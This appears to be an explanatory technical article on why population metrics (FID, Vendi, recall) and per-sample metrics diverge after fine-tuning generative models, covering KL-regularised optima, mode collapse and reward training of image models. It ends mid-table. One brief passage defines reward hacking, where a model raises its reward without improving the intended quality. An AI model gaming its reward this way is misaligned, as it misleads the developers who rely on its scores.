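# When population metrics and per-sample metrics disagree after fine-tuning: a sign of collapse or a measurement error?

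## What do population metrics and per-sample metrics measure?

A generative model is a neural network that produces new images, videos or text after training on a large collection of existing ones. Its outputs are random draws from a probability distribution, so researchers need many of them to judge the model. A per-sample metric scores each output separately, and the model's score is the average. A population metric measures how far a whole set of outputs is from real data, or how much variety the set contains.

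A better model usually scores better on both population metrics and per-sample metrics. After fine-tuning, though, the average output sometimes scores better while the set of outputs drifts away from the data or loses variety. The reverse also happens. Researchers often take such a disagreement as a sign of mode collapse, in which a model stops producing some of the kinds of output it should. The disagreement may also come from random variation in the measurements or from the metric's setup.

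### Post-training

Developers first train a large model on broad data, such as text and pictures from the web. Post-training is any training after that, and the starting checkpoint is the model before the post-training under study. Supervised fine-tuning is post-training on chosen examples. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) trained GPT language models further on 159 GB of Python code. The resulting model, Codex, solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one attempt at each, while GPT-3 solved none.

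Preference training starts from people's comparisons of outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer fits a reward model to the comparisons and then trains the generator to score well on it. Direct preference optimization fits the generator to the comparisons without a separate reward model. Where a program can check the answer, as with arithmetic, the check can replace the reward model, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A common algorithm for RLVR, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of attempts at one problem and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Distillation trains a model to imitate a teacher model, which may be a copy of itself.

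Image models go through similar training. A diffusion model turns noise into a picture over many small steps. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned such a model by passing the gradient of a reward directly back into one of the late steps.

### Scores for single outputs

Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, write the per-sample quality of a generator $G$ as an expectation,

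$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim G}[q(x)],$$

where $q$ is any function that scores one output. For accuracy, $q$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

For ImageReward, $q$ is a neural network that takes a prompt and an image and returns a number. Xu and colleagues collected 136,892 pairs of images that annotators had ranked for the same prompt, kept 6,399 for testing and trained the network on the rest. The training loss is $-\log\sigma(f(\text{better})-f(\text{worse}))$, where $f$ is the network's score and $\sigma$ the logistic function, so the loss falls as the preferred image's score rises relative to the other's.

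The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is an older, cruder metric that compares a generated video frame with the true frame pixel by pixel. It equals $10\log_{10}(\text{MAX}^2/\text{MSE})$, where MAX is the largest possible pixel value and MSE is the mean squared error. *Towards Accurate Generative Models of Video* (Unterthiner, Marinier and colleagues, 2018) notes that PSNR tracks people's judgement of video quality poorly and can't be used where no true frame exists.

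All these scores are averages, and an average takes no account of how the outputs relate to each other. For a given prompt, a model that always returns the top-scoring picture gets at least as high an ImageReward score as any model that varies its output. If the outputs of two models are mixed in equal parts, a per-sample metric of the mixture is exactly halfway between the two models' scores. A population metric need not be. For example, if one model draws only cats and the other only dogs, the mixture has more variety than either model's output.

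### Scores for whole sets

A population metric is a function of the whole output distribution that cannot be calculated by averaging scores for individual outputs. Some population metrics need a reference set, usually real samples, for comparison.

The best known is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced for images. The evaluator passes generated and real images through Inception, a network that classifies photographs, and records 2,048 numbers per image from a late layer. Each set of images becomes a cloud of points. With $\mu_r,\Sigma_r$ for the mean and covariance of the real cloud and $\mu_g,\Sigma_g$ for the generated one,

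$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_g-\mu_r\rVert^2+\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma_g+\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma_r-2\operatorname{Tr}\sqrt{\Sigma_g\Sigma_r}.$$

Lower scores are better. A score of zero means that the two sets of features have the same mean and covariance, though their distributions may still differ. The Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) of Unterthiner and colleagues applies the same formula to features from I3D, a network that recognises human actions in video clips.

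Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018), in *Demystifying MMD GANs*, proposed a relative, the Kernel Inception Distance (KID). It uses Inception features too, but measures similarity between pairs of images with a cubic kernel $k(a,b)=(a^\top b/d+1)^3$, where $d$ is the number of features:

$$\text{KID}=\mathbb{E}\,k(x,x')+\mathbb{E}\,k(y,y')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y),$$

with $x,x'$ generated and $y,y'$ real. The score is small when generated images resemble real ones about as much as each kind resembles itself. Because the kernel is cubic, KID depends on skewness as well as on mean and covariance. It also has an unbiased estimator, whereas FID computed from a finite sample carries a bias.

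Precision and recall split the comparison in two. In the version of Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, the evaluator draws a ball around every point of a cloud, out to that point's third nearest neighbour, and treats the union of the balls as the region the cloud occupies. Then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\#\{\text{generated points in the real region}\}}{\#\{\text{generated points}\}},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\#\{\text{real points in the generated region}\}}{\#\{\text{real points}\}}.$$

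Recall is a population metric, but precision is a per-sample metric, because once the region of real images is fixed, each generated image is either inside or outside it, and the score is the average. A gain in precision with a loss in recall is therefore a disagreement in the sense used here, even though people report the two together as if they were the same kind of metric.

Other population metrics take the outputs alone. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrow from ecology the idea of an effective number of species. Their user picks a similarity function $k$ that equals 1 for identical items and fills a matrix $K$ with the similarities of all $n$ outputs. With $\lambda_i$ for the eigenvalues of $K/n$,

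$$\text{Vendi}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big).$$

The value ranges from 1, when all outputs are identical, to $n$, when no two have anything in common, so it can be interpreted as a count of distinct elements or modes. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, a taxonomy of such scores, groups it with measures that mostly share this interpretation.

The collision probability is simpler. It is the chance that two independent outputs for the same prompt coincide. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, define it for a distribution $\pi$ as

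$$C(\pi)=\sum_a\pi(a)^2,\qquad\text{or, with a similarity } k,\qquad C_k(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{Y,Y'\sim\pi}[k(Y,Y')].$$

The version with $k$ suits long outputs, which almost never match word for word. Its inverse, $1/C$, is again an effective number of choices.

A set of 90 blue diamonds and 10 yellow squares, with no similarity between the two kinds, has a Vendi score of 1.38. Its collision probability is $0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$, which gives an effective number of 1.22. Both values are correct, but they weight the rare squares differently. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) makes that weighting adjustable through a parameter called the order. At order 0.1 the same set counts as 1.90 kinds, and at infinite order, where only the most common kind matters, it counts as 1.11. The paper recommends small orders for measuring diversity and the infinite order for detecting duplicates and memorised training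 items, which is one way to distinguish collapse from overfitting.

A score computed from the outputs alone has no correct value. By convention, more variety improves the score, but a model can also be too varied. Skobelev and colleagues therefore divide the model's collision probability by that of the target distribution. A ratio above 1 means mode collapse, and a ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as the target. A ratio below 1 means over-dispersion. Unlike a score computed from the outputs alone, this ratio requires a reference set.

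### The in-between case of pass@k

For problems with checkable answers, researchers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ at each attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k,$$

and the benchmark score is the average over problems. At $k=1$ this is ordinary accuracy.

Nobody knows $p$, so Chen and colleagues draw $n\ge k$ attempts per problem, count the $c$ correct ones and compute

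$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts picked from the $n$ are all wrong. Substituting the observed rate $c/n$ for $p$ in the first formula gives values that are too low on average. Suppose $p=0.5$ and $n=k=2$, so the true pass@2 is 0.75. The substitution gives 0, 0.75 or 1 with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, which averages 0.625. The estimator above gives 0, 1 or 1 with the same probabilities, which averages 0.75.

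Pass@$k$ resembles a population metric because it scores a set of attempts, and at large $k$ it responds to variety. For a version of Codex with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that the best sampling temperature, which controls how random the draws are, was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. But *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (Rath, Dandekar and colleagues, 2026) points out that the formula for a problem depends on the outputs only through the success rate, $p$. If two models have the same success rate, they get the same pass@$k$ at every $k$, even if one writes the same correct solution every time it succeeds and the other finds ten different ones.

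Both observations hold because pass@k depends on how success is spread across problems. Suppose one model solves each of two problems half the time, and another always solves the first and never the second. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5, but at ten attempts the first model scores 0.999 and the second still scores 0.5. A higher temperature can help at large $k$ by giving the model a small chance of solving hard problems, even if it makes the model less reliable on easy ones. So pass@k can detect when a model solves a narrower range of problems, but not when it solves them in fewer ways.

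### How a shift and a collapse get the same Fréchet distance

Population metrics with a reference set have an ambiguity of their own, and one dimension is enough to show it. If each output is a single number, the Fréchet formula reduces to

$$(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2+(\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Let the reference have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the starting checkpoint match it exactly. The table gives three normal distributions that post-training might produce, along with the averages of two possible per-sample scores.

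| Model | Fréchet distance | Average of $q(x)=x$ | Average of $q(x)=-x^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint (mean 0, deviation 1) | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Shifted (mean 0.5, deviation 1) | 0.25 | 0.5 | −1.25 |
| Collapsed (mean 0, deviation 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Over-dispersed (mean 0, deviation 1.5) | 0.25 | 0 | −2.25 |

The shifted model has lost no variety and the collapsed model has lost half its spread, yet both have a Fréchet distance of 0.25, as does a model that is too varied. If the per-sample score favours large values, the shift makes the metrics disagree, because the average output improves by 0.5 while the Fréchet distance worsens. If the score favours typical values near zero, the collapse makes them disagree. Opposite movements in the two metrics therefore don't show whether the model has shifted or collapsed.

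KID separates the two tied models, scoring the shifted one 3.58 and the collapsed one 1.69. But the score is little help with diagnosis, because a smaller shift would also score 1.69. Measuring spread directly, here with the standard deviation, distinguishes collapse from a shift.

The same thing happens with real images. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020) credits Sajjadi and colleagues with observing that two generators can have similar FID but quite different fidelity and diversity. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues describe two set-ups of StyleGAN, a generator of faces, with almost equal FIDs. One produced good faces with reduced variation, while the other kept the variation but nearly all its faces were of low quality.

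A model can shift along some features and narrow along others, and FID combines these changes into one number. Lee and Kim compared images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image model, with photographs from the COCO dataset. The FID was 14.6, and they looked separately at the three directions in feature space that contributed most to it. Along the largest contributor, the generated images had a different mean from the photographs. Along the second, the means matched but the generated images had only 0.56 times the variance of the photographs, and along the third they had 1.16 times the variance.

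The sum of a shift and a loss of spread also appears in work on *model* collapse, the decay of models trained on synthetic data over successive generations. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) analyses a loop that keeps only the samples nearest to a preferred point. Under its assumptions, the variance goes to zero, and the squared distance from the original distribution converges to the squared shift of the mean plus the original variance. Mode collapse is a different process that needs no such loop and can follow a single round of fine-tuning.

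### What a disagreement can mean

In a comparison by Xu and colleagues, the two kinds of metric disagreed in a typical way about Openjourney, a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on pictures from the image service Midjourney. On COCO captions, Openjourney had a better average ImageReward than Stable Diffusion 1.4, a close relative of its starting checkpoint (−0.046 against −0.086), but a worse FID (20.7 against 17.9). Openjourney may have lost variety, or it may have moved toward a glossier style that people like and COCO's photographs lack. The researchers' own ranking of images for real users' prompts put Openjourney first of six models, which fits the second explanation. However, they ranked only each model's best image out of ten, so the ranking is weak evidence about variety.

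Heusel and colleagues describe mode collapse as large amounts of probability concentrating on a few regions, so that the variety of the real data is lost even though the samples may be perfectly meaningful. For generated cell data, *Scalable Single-Cell Gene Expression Generation with Latent Diffusion Models* (2025) associates collapse with high precision and low recall, and diffuse, low-quality output with low precision and high recall. The second pattern often occurs with over-dispersion, where outputs vary more than the target does.

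Overfitting is a separate fault from collapse. A model can fit its training examples so closely that it reproduces them. It can also fit the metric, so that its reward improves but the quality the reward was meant to measure does not, which is called reward hacking. Overfitting may accompany collapse, but it can also occur without it, as in a model that has memorised a million varied photographs.

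| | Population metric improves | Population metric worsens |
|---|---|---|
| **Per-sample metric improves** | Real progress; memorised training data; a reference set that overlaps the training data | Mode collapse; a shift toward preferred outputs with variety intact; reward hacking; an unsuitable reference set; random error |
| **Per-sample metric worsens** | Recovery from an earlier collapse; over-dispersion, if the population metric only counts variety; a fault that the population metric misses; random error | Damage from too much training; overfitting to a small dataset; collapse onto poor outputs; a set-up that cuts outputs short |

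Precision and recall can also agree on a high score when a generator has collapsed. *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (2020) constructs a "generator" that returns only two training images, chosen to lie as far apart as possible. Each image is the other's nearest neighbour, so the balls around them are large enough to cover practically all the data, and precision and recall both equal 1. This result depends on evaluating only two outputs. The usual procedure would evaluate thousands of copies of each image, so the nearest neighbours would be duplicates at distance zero and recall would drop to almost zero.

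Random error is variation that more samples or more training runs would average out. Drawing new outputs from a checkpoint changes the score a little, and so does stopping training slightly earlier. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues saw StyleGAN's FID vary by up to 14% in either direction between consecutive training iterations. Other models may well vary less, but with a generator like that, a 10% worsening between one checkpoint before fine-tuning and one after would be very weak evidence that fine-tuning had harmed the model. The evaluator would need to score more checkpoints, because drawing more images from the same two would not average out the variation between iterations.

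Systematic error comes from the set-up: the reference set, the feature network, or a token limit that cuts long answers off. Repeating the measurement only makes the evaluator more confident in a misleading number. FVD is a good example, since it shifts with details as small as the compression settings of the images, a finding that *Generating Long Videos of Dynamic Scenes* (2022) reports from earlier work by Skorokhodov and colleagues. (FID's finite-sample bias sits awkwardly between the two kinds of error: it shrinks with a larger sample but survives any number of repeats at the same size.)

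Testing both versions of a model with the same set-up removes some of the systematic error, because the same mistake enters both scores, but it doesn't remove all of it. If post-training makes the model's answers longer, a token limit that rarely affected the starting checkpoint can cut off many of the new model's answers. The two scores are then no longer comparable, even though the test is the same.

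## Why can fine-tuning push the two kinds of metric apart?

### A single output gives the best average

A model's average score, $\sum_x p(x)\,q(x)$, is linear in the probabilities $p(x)$ of its outputs, so always returning the top-scoring output maximises it. If several outputs tie for the top score, any mixture of them does equally well.

Suppose training moves a small probability $\varepsilon$ from output $j$ to output $i$. The average score changes by $\varepsilon(q_i-q_j)$ and the collision probability by $2\varepsilon(p_i-p_j)+2\varepsilon^2$, where $q$ is an output's score and $p$ is its probability before the move. Moving probability to a better output therefore raises the average score by the same amount however common that output already is. If the better output is also the more common one, the collision probability rises too, so the average score improves while diversity falls.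 If the starting checkpoint's most common output scores poorly, moving probability from it to rarer, better outputs improves both metrics, at least at first.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, apply the point to language models. Reinforcement learning on reward alone has a degenerate optimum, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly and training explores every possible sequence. A collapse therefore doesn't prove reward hacking or poor exploration. They concede that a user may want only the single best output in translation or summarisation, but the spread of outputs is still useful as a measure of the model's uncertainty.

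Supervised fine-tuning does not push the model toward one output in this way. Its loss, the average of $-\log p(x)$ over examples from the target distribution, is lowest when the model matches that distribution. Skobelev and colleagues found that with enough examples, the variety of the model's outputs moves toward the target's.

### The optimum with a KL penalty

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting checkpoint, $p_{\text{ref}}$. The usual penalty is the KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}$, which is zero only when the two distributions are the same. With a reward $r$ and a penalty strength $\beta$, training maximises

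$$J(p)=\sum_x p(x)\,r(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}).$$

Collecting the terms gives

$$J(p)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*),\qquad p^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Only the second term depends on $p$, and it is at its best when $p=p^*$. The formula isn't specific to text: Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT*, state it for video diffusion models. Korbak and colleagues interpret $p^*$ as a Bayesian posterior, with the starting checkpoint as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence.

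In this example, a prompt has four possible answers. The starting checkpoint gives them probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and their rewards are 1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0. The effective number of answers in the table is one divided by the collision probability.

| | Probabilities of the four answers | Mean reward | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 0.400, 0.300, 0.200, 0.100 | 0.850 | 3.33 |
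| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.450, 0.305, 0.204, 0.041 | 0.908 | 2.95 |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 0.685, 0.189, 0.126, 0.000 | 0.968 | 1.92 |
| Optimum at β = 0.05 | 0.855, 0.087, 0.058, 0.000 | 0.986 | 1.35 |
| Optimum at β = 0.02 | 0.992, 0.005, 0.003, 0.000 | 0.999 | 1.02 |

Most of the improvement in reward comes from dropping the worthless fourth answer. A model that dropped it and kept the other three in their original proportions would have a mean reward of 0.944 and 2.79 effective answers. The optimum at β = 0.1 has a mean reward 0.024 higher than that, but almost one fewer effective answer.

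So at β = 0.1, a fall from 3.3 effective answers to 1.9 is what the developer specified. A fall to 1 would overshoot the optimum. A model that always gives the first answer has a mean reward of 1, but its KL divergence from the starting checkpoint is $\log 2.5\approx0.92$, so $J$ is only 0.908, compared with 0.946 at the optimum. At β = 0.02, though, the specified optimum would itself be a near-total collapse. β has to be interpreted relative to the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect on $p^*$ as halving β.

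A real model has too many possible answers to list, but an evaluator can still use the formula as a check. At the optimum, $\log\frac{p^*(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}=\frac{r(x)}{\beta}-\log Z$ for every output, so if the evaluator plots the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities against the reward for one prompt, the points should lie on a line of slope $1/\beta$. In the example, the second and third answers have equal rewards, so the second should remain 1.5 times as likely as the third at every β. If training has made it ten times as likely, something other than the stated objective is narrowing the outputs.

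A KL penalty does not rule out collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the starting checkpoint gives every action some probability, so does the optimum, and calls this avoiding mode collapse. The proof is right, but a nonzero probability can be negligible. At β = 0.02, all four answers in the example still have some probability, but the effective number is 1.02.

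### Do common settings specify a narrow optimum?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that they do. Dividing $p^*$ for one output by $p^*$ for another cancels $Z$ and leaves

$$\log\frac{p^*(x_1)}{p^*(x_2)}=\log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x_1)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_2)}+\frac{r(x_1)-r(x_2)}{\beta}.$$

If two outputs start equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, reportedly a common value, the higher-reward output ends up $e^{100}$ times as likely as the other, a 44-digit number. A reward difference of 0.1 could easily be noise in the reward model.

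When the rewards are equal, the last term is zero and the two outputs keep their original ratio at every penalty strength β. This is the usual case in RLVR, where every correct answer scores 1. A correct answer that starts out fifteen times rarer than another stays fifteen times rarer. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a narrow optimum too, because they call a solution multimodal only if all high-reward outputs have high probability. But the optimum preserves the starting checkpoint's mix of correct answers, so the argument about equal rewards explains why training doesn't add variety among them and doesn't show that training removes any.

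When outputs differ in both reward and starting probability, β determines which one dominates. In one of the paper's simulations, the more likely of two good outputs had a reward of 0.75 and the rarer one had a reward of 1. The formula predicts that the preference flips at β ≈ 0.132, and in the simulation it flipped between 0.15 and 0.10.

They also reject the popular explanation that collapse happens because the penalty above is the "reverse" KL divergence. Textbooks call this divergence mode-seeking because a simple distribution fitted with it tends to cover only one peak of a complicated target. A single bell curve, for example, can't fit two separate peaks. A large neural network is flexible enough to fit both, so the shape of $p^*$ matters more than the direction of the divergence.

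All this assumes that training reaches the exact optimum and that the KL penalty is on. The penalty is often absent. *Lecture 10* of the RLHF Book, an online textbook, notes that not all RLVR uses one. Training may also miss the optimum, as one of GX-Chen and colleagues' own experiments suggests. They trained a three-billion-parameter language model to write a random integer, either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for each. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up writing a single number, usually 1, which the starting checkpoint already favoured. Equal rewards should have preserved the original ratio of 1s to 2s. Any run that settled on 2 had therefore clearly gone past the optimum, and the others probably had too, unless the starting checkpoint almost never wrote 2.

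On open-ended chat prompts, the damage was milder. GRPO raised the reward from 10.9 to 14.8. One measure of semantic diversity worsened from 0.220 to 0.193, but the wording became more varied.

### How expected return alone can favour one outcome

A possible reason for overshooting lies in the path that training takes. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study a model that picks one of several outcomes and receives a reward only at the end. The probabilities come from a softmax, meaning that each is proportional to $e^{z_i}$ for an adjustable number $z_i$, and training follows the exact gradient of the expected reward in infinitely small steps. Then

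$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j,$$

where the advantage $a_i$ is the reward of outcome $i$ minus the current average reward. The model samples common outcomes more often, so they receive more of the update. If two outcomes are equally good and better than average, the commoner one pulls ahead, which makes its next update larger still.

The argument needs at least one worse outcome, so that the good ones are above average. Sinha and colleagues write that it doesn't need unequal rewards, but that isn't quite right, because if every outcome has the same reward, every advantage is zero and the ratios don't change. In the four-answer example, if the first three answers have a reward of 1 and the fourth has a reward of 0, solving the equation gives 2.52 effective answers when accuracy reaches 99% and 1.92 at 99.9%. With unlimited training, the first answer ends up with all the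 probability. The KL-regularised optimum for the same rewards would keep about 2.79 effective answers however small β was.

The two theories differ on tied rewards because they analyse different objectives. Under expected return alone, any mixture of the three correct answers is optimal, and the training dynamics determine which mixture results. A KL penalty removes that freedom by pulling the model back toward $p^*$. Sinha and colleagues accept that the penalty opposes the collapse, but they see it as a setting the developer has to tune rather than a cure. In a real network, changing one answer's probability also changes others through shared parameters, an effect the equation leaves out.

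In a grid experiment by Sinha and colleagues, an agent could reach outcome A by 35 paths and outcome B by 7, with equal rewards. Spreading probability evenly over the paths would send it to A 83% of the time. With GRPO and an entropy bonus, a term that favours randomness, the agent found both outcomes early but eventually reached A almost 100% of the time. Dividing each reward by the outcome's frequency in the sampled group kept A and B at comparable frequencies.

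On a benchmark that asks a language model for as many valid causal graphs as possible, the same correction raised the share of valid graphs recovered from 16% to 44%, with a KL penalty in both cases. This compares two training methods, so it doesn't show how much of the shortfall existed before training.

### Annotators' preference for typical text

In preference training the reward itself may favour common outputs. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, tested this on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for correctness and for overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and measured how probable two base models found each response. More probable text got higher helpfulness ratings. They model the reward as

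$$r(x)=r_{\text{true}}(x)+\alpha\log p_{\text{ref}}(x),$$

and estimate α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with the other. Substituting this reward into the KL-regularised optimum gives

$$p^*(x)\propto p_{\text{ref}}(x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(x)/\beta}.$$

An exponent above 1 sharpens the starting distribution, much as a lower sampling temperature does. Suppose the three good answers in the example are equally good and α is twice β, so the exponent is 3. Their probabilities become 0.65, 0.27 and 0.08, and the effective number falls from 2.79 to about 2.0. GX-Chen and colleagues' formula preserves the ratio between tied answers, but a small bias toward typical text breaks the tie in favour of the more common one.

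This account assumes that the reward model learns the annotators' bias and that the bias is proportional to log-probability. The clean result about collapse also requires true rewards to be nearly tied, which is plausible for jokes and stories but less so for proofs. Responses matched on correctness can still differ in clarity or coherence. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that text sampled to be improbable is often defective, so some of the measured preference for probable text may be a preference for better writing. It cites another finding that language models acting as judges also favour text to which they assign high probability, whoever wrote it, so replacing human annotators with models wouldn't obviously help.

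A fine-tuned model's outputs can become lopsided even when the annotators are unbiased and merely disagree. Suppose 60% of them prefer one answer to another. A reward model fitted with the logistic loss used for ImageReward learns a reward gap of $\log(0.6/0.4)\approx0.41$. If the starting checkpoint gives both answers equally often, the optimum at β = 1 reproduces the 60:40 split, but at β = 0.1 it gives the majority's answer 98% of the time. If the starting checkpoint gives that answer 10% of the time, the optimum at β = 1 raises its share only to 14%. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that the penalty can pass on the starting checkpoint's bias and, in certain cases, push the split toward 0% and 100%. The paper calls the extreme case preference collapse.

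### When the best guess never occurs

Metrics that compare an output with a true answer, such as PSNR, can conflict with population metrics for a different reason. Suppose a model has to predict where a ball will come out after rolling behind a screen. The ball comes out at position −1 or +1, each half the time, and the model can't tell which from the input.

| Prediction | Mean squared error | Fréchet distance from the true positions |
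|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.5 or +0.5 at random | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| −1 or +1 at random | 2 | 0 |
| Always +1 | 2 | 2 |

Predicting 0 gives the smallest error, even though the ball never appears there. In a video, this prediction would be a blur between the two positions. Guessing a side at random reproduces the true distribution but doubles the error. Always predicting +1 is mode collapse in the strict sense. It has the same error as random guessing and a much worse Fréchet distance, so it can't be justified by the conflict between the metrics.

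Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, prove the general result for image restoration, where a model recovers an image from a noisy or blurred copy. Let $D$ be the largest average error allowed, under any measure of error, and let $P(D)$ be the smallest distance between the distributions of restored and real images that can be attained within that limit. As $D$ shrinks, $P(D)$ stays the same or grows. If the distance between distributions is convex, as KL and most common choices are, then $P(D)$ is convex too, so each further reduction in $D$ raises $P(D)$ by at least as much as the previous reduction of the same size. In the ball example, reducing the error from 1.25 to 1 quadruples the Fréchet distance.

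Blau and Michaeli show that no error measure reliably avoids the conflict when the copy leaves the original uncertain. For any measure with a unique best estimator, arbitrarily small changes to the data can make that estimator's outputs depart from the real distribution. The conflict can arise even when the best estimate isn't an average. Suppose the true value is −1, 0 or +1 with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and the model receives it with added Gaussian noise of variance 1. The guess most likely to be exactly right is then always −1 or +1, so a model tuned for accuracy never outputs 0, even though 0 makes up a fifth of the data. In their experiment with noisy handwritten digits, which included some blank images, the most probable reconstruction was blank more often as the noise increased.

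A model can match the real distribution exactly by drawing each reconstruction at random from the possibilities that fit the input, and its squared error is then twice the minimum. Doubling the error lowers PSNR by 3 dB, so the trade-off alone can't explain a larger drop below the best achievable score.

Blau and Michaeli also compared 16 methods for enlarging images fourfold. No method did well on both error and naturalness, and among the best methods, those with lower error produced less natural images under all six error measures. Their measure of naturalness, NIQE, scores images one at a time, so it is only a proxy for a distance between distributions. *Rethinking Lossy Compression* (Blau and Michaeli, 2019) extends the theorem to compression, where requiring natural-looking output generally means using more bits or accepting more error. Researchers have since tested the trade-off on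 driving video.

The two kinds of metric conflict only when a method is near the best performance the input allows. Methods far from that limit can improve on both. In the digit experiment, a network trained partly to fool a discriminator had the same squared error as the rule that picks the most probable image, but its output distribution was much closer to the real one.

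## What do the metrics show when image models are trained on a reward?

Researchers can test the theory directly on image models trained on a reward, by generating many images for one prompt and measuring how alike they are. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond the Dirac Delta* with two open models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They compared their own training method, DRIFT, with plain reward training and several other methods meant to preserve variety.

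### The DRIFT experiments

The rewards were PickScore and HPSv2, two networks trained on people's choices between images made from the same prompt. Liu, Li and colleagues rescaled both to run from 0 to 1, so a doubled reward doesn't mean the images are twice as good. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on prompts about 45 common animals, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 on more complicated scenes. In the main test, each model generated 40 images for each of 40 prompts, with the same random seeds.

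Two of the diversity scores measure the average squared distance between pairs of images generated from the same prompt. One uses the features of DreamSim, a network tuned to people's judgements of visual similarity, and the other uses the features of CLIP, which matches images with captions. The study also reports the Vendi score, recall and FID. Recall and FID use images from the starting checkpoint, not photographs, as the reference set.

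The comparison covers six other training methods. The first is DDPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm for diffusion models. The second and third are GRPO alone and GRPO with a KL penalty of strength 0.001. Nabla-GFlowNet trains the model toward a reward-weighted version of the starting distribution, and GARDO applies its KL penalty selectively and gives extra weight to unusual images. The sixth, from *DiverseGRPO* by Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), groups a prompt's images by similarity and gives a bonus to images in small groups. The comparison also includes CADS, which involves no training and adds noise to the encoded prompt during sampling.

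DRIFT makes three changes to GRPO. It generates twice as many images as it needs and trains on a tightly clustered half, it adds noise to the encoded prompts during training, and it gives each image a bonus for its DreamSim distance from the other images generated for the same prompt.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with PickScore, plain GRPO improved the reward from 0.27 to 0.59, but the Vendi score worsened from 79.0 to 36.9, recall from 1 to 0.20 and DreamSim diversity from 0.75 to 0.38. DRIFT reached a reward of 0.92 with a Vendi score of 44.9 and a recall of 0.30, recovering only about a fifth of the Vendi score that GRPO had lost. It recovered about half of the lost DreamSim diversity, but that is weaker evidence because DRIFT trains on DreamSim distances.

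The Vendi score must pool the images of all prompts, since 40 images of one prompt could score at most 40. A drop could therefore also mean that pictures of different animals have become more alike. That can't be the whole explanation, because the DreamSim score shows that images of the same prompt have become more alike too. The squared distance between them halved, which corresponds to a spread about 29% smaller within each prompt.

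A larger test, with 100 prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.5, added FID. These are the results with PickScore:

| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Reward | DreamSim | CLIP | Recall | Vendi | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 0.297 | 0.751 | 0.275 | 1.00 | 94.1 | 0 |
| CADS (no training) | 0.279 | 0.777 | 0.296 | 0.65 | 97.4 | 8.3 |
| DDPO | 0.636 | 0.427 | 0.135 | 0.22 | 47.7 | 24.2 |
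| GRPO | 0.703 | 0.414 | 0.135 | 0.22 | 43.7 | 23.7 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.667 | 0.472 | 0.139 | 0.34 | 55.0 | 18.1 |
| Nabla-GFlowNet | 0.891 | 0.459 | 0.136 | 0.34 | 55.9 | 19.0 |
| GARDO | 0.818 | 0.467 | 0.145 | 0.26 | 48.8 | 24.1 |
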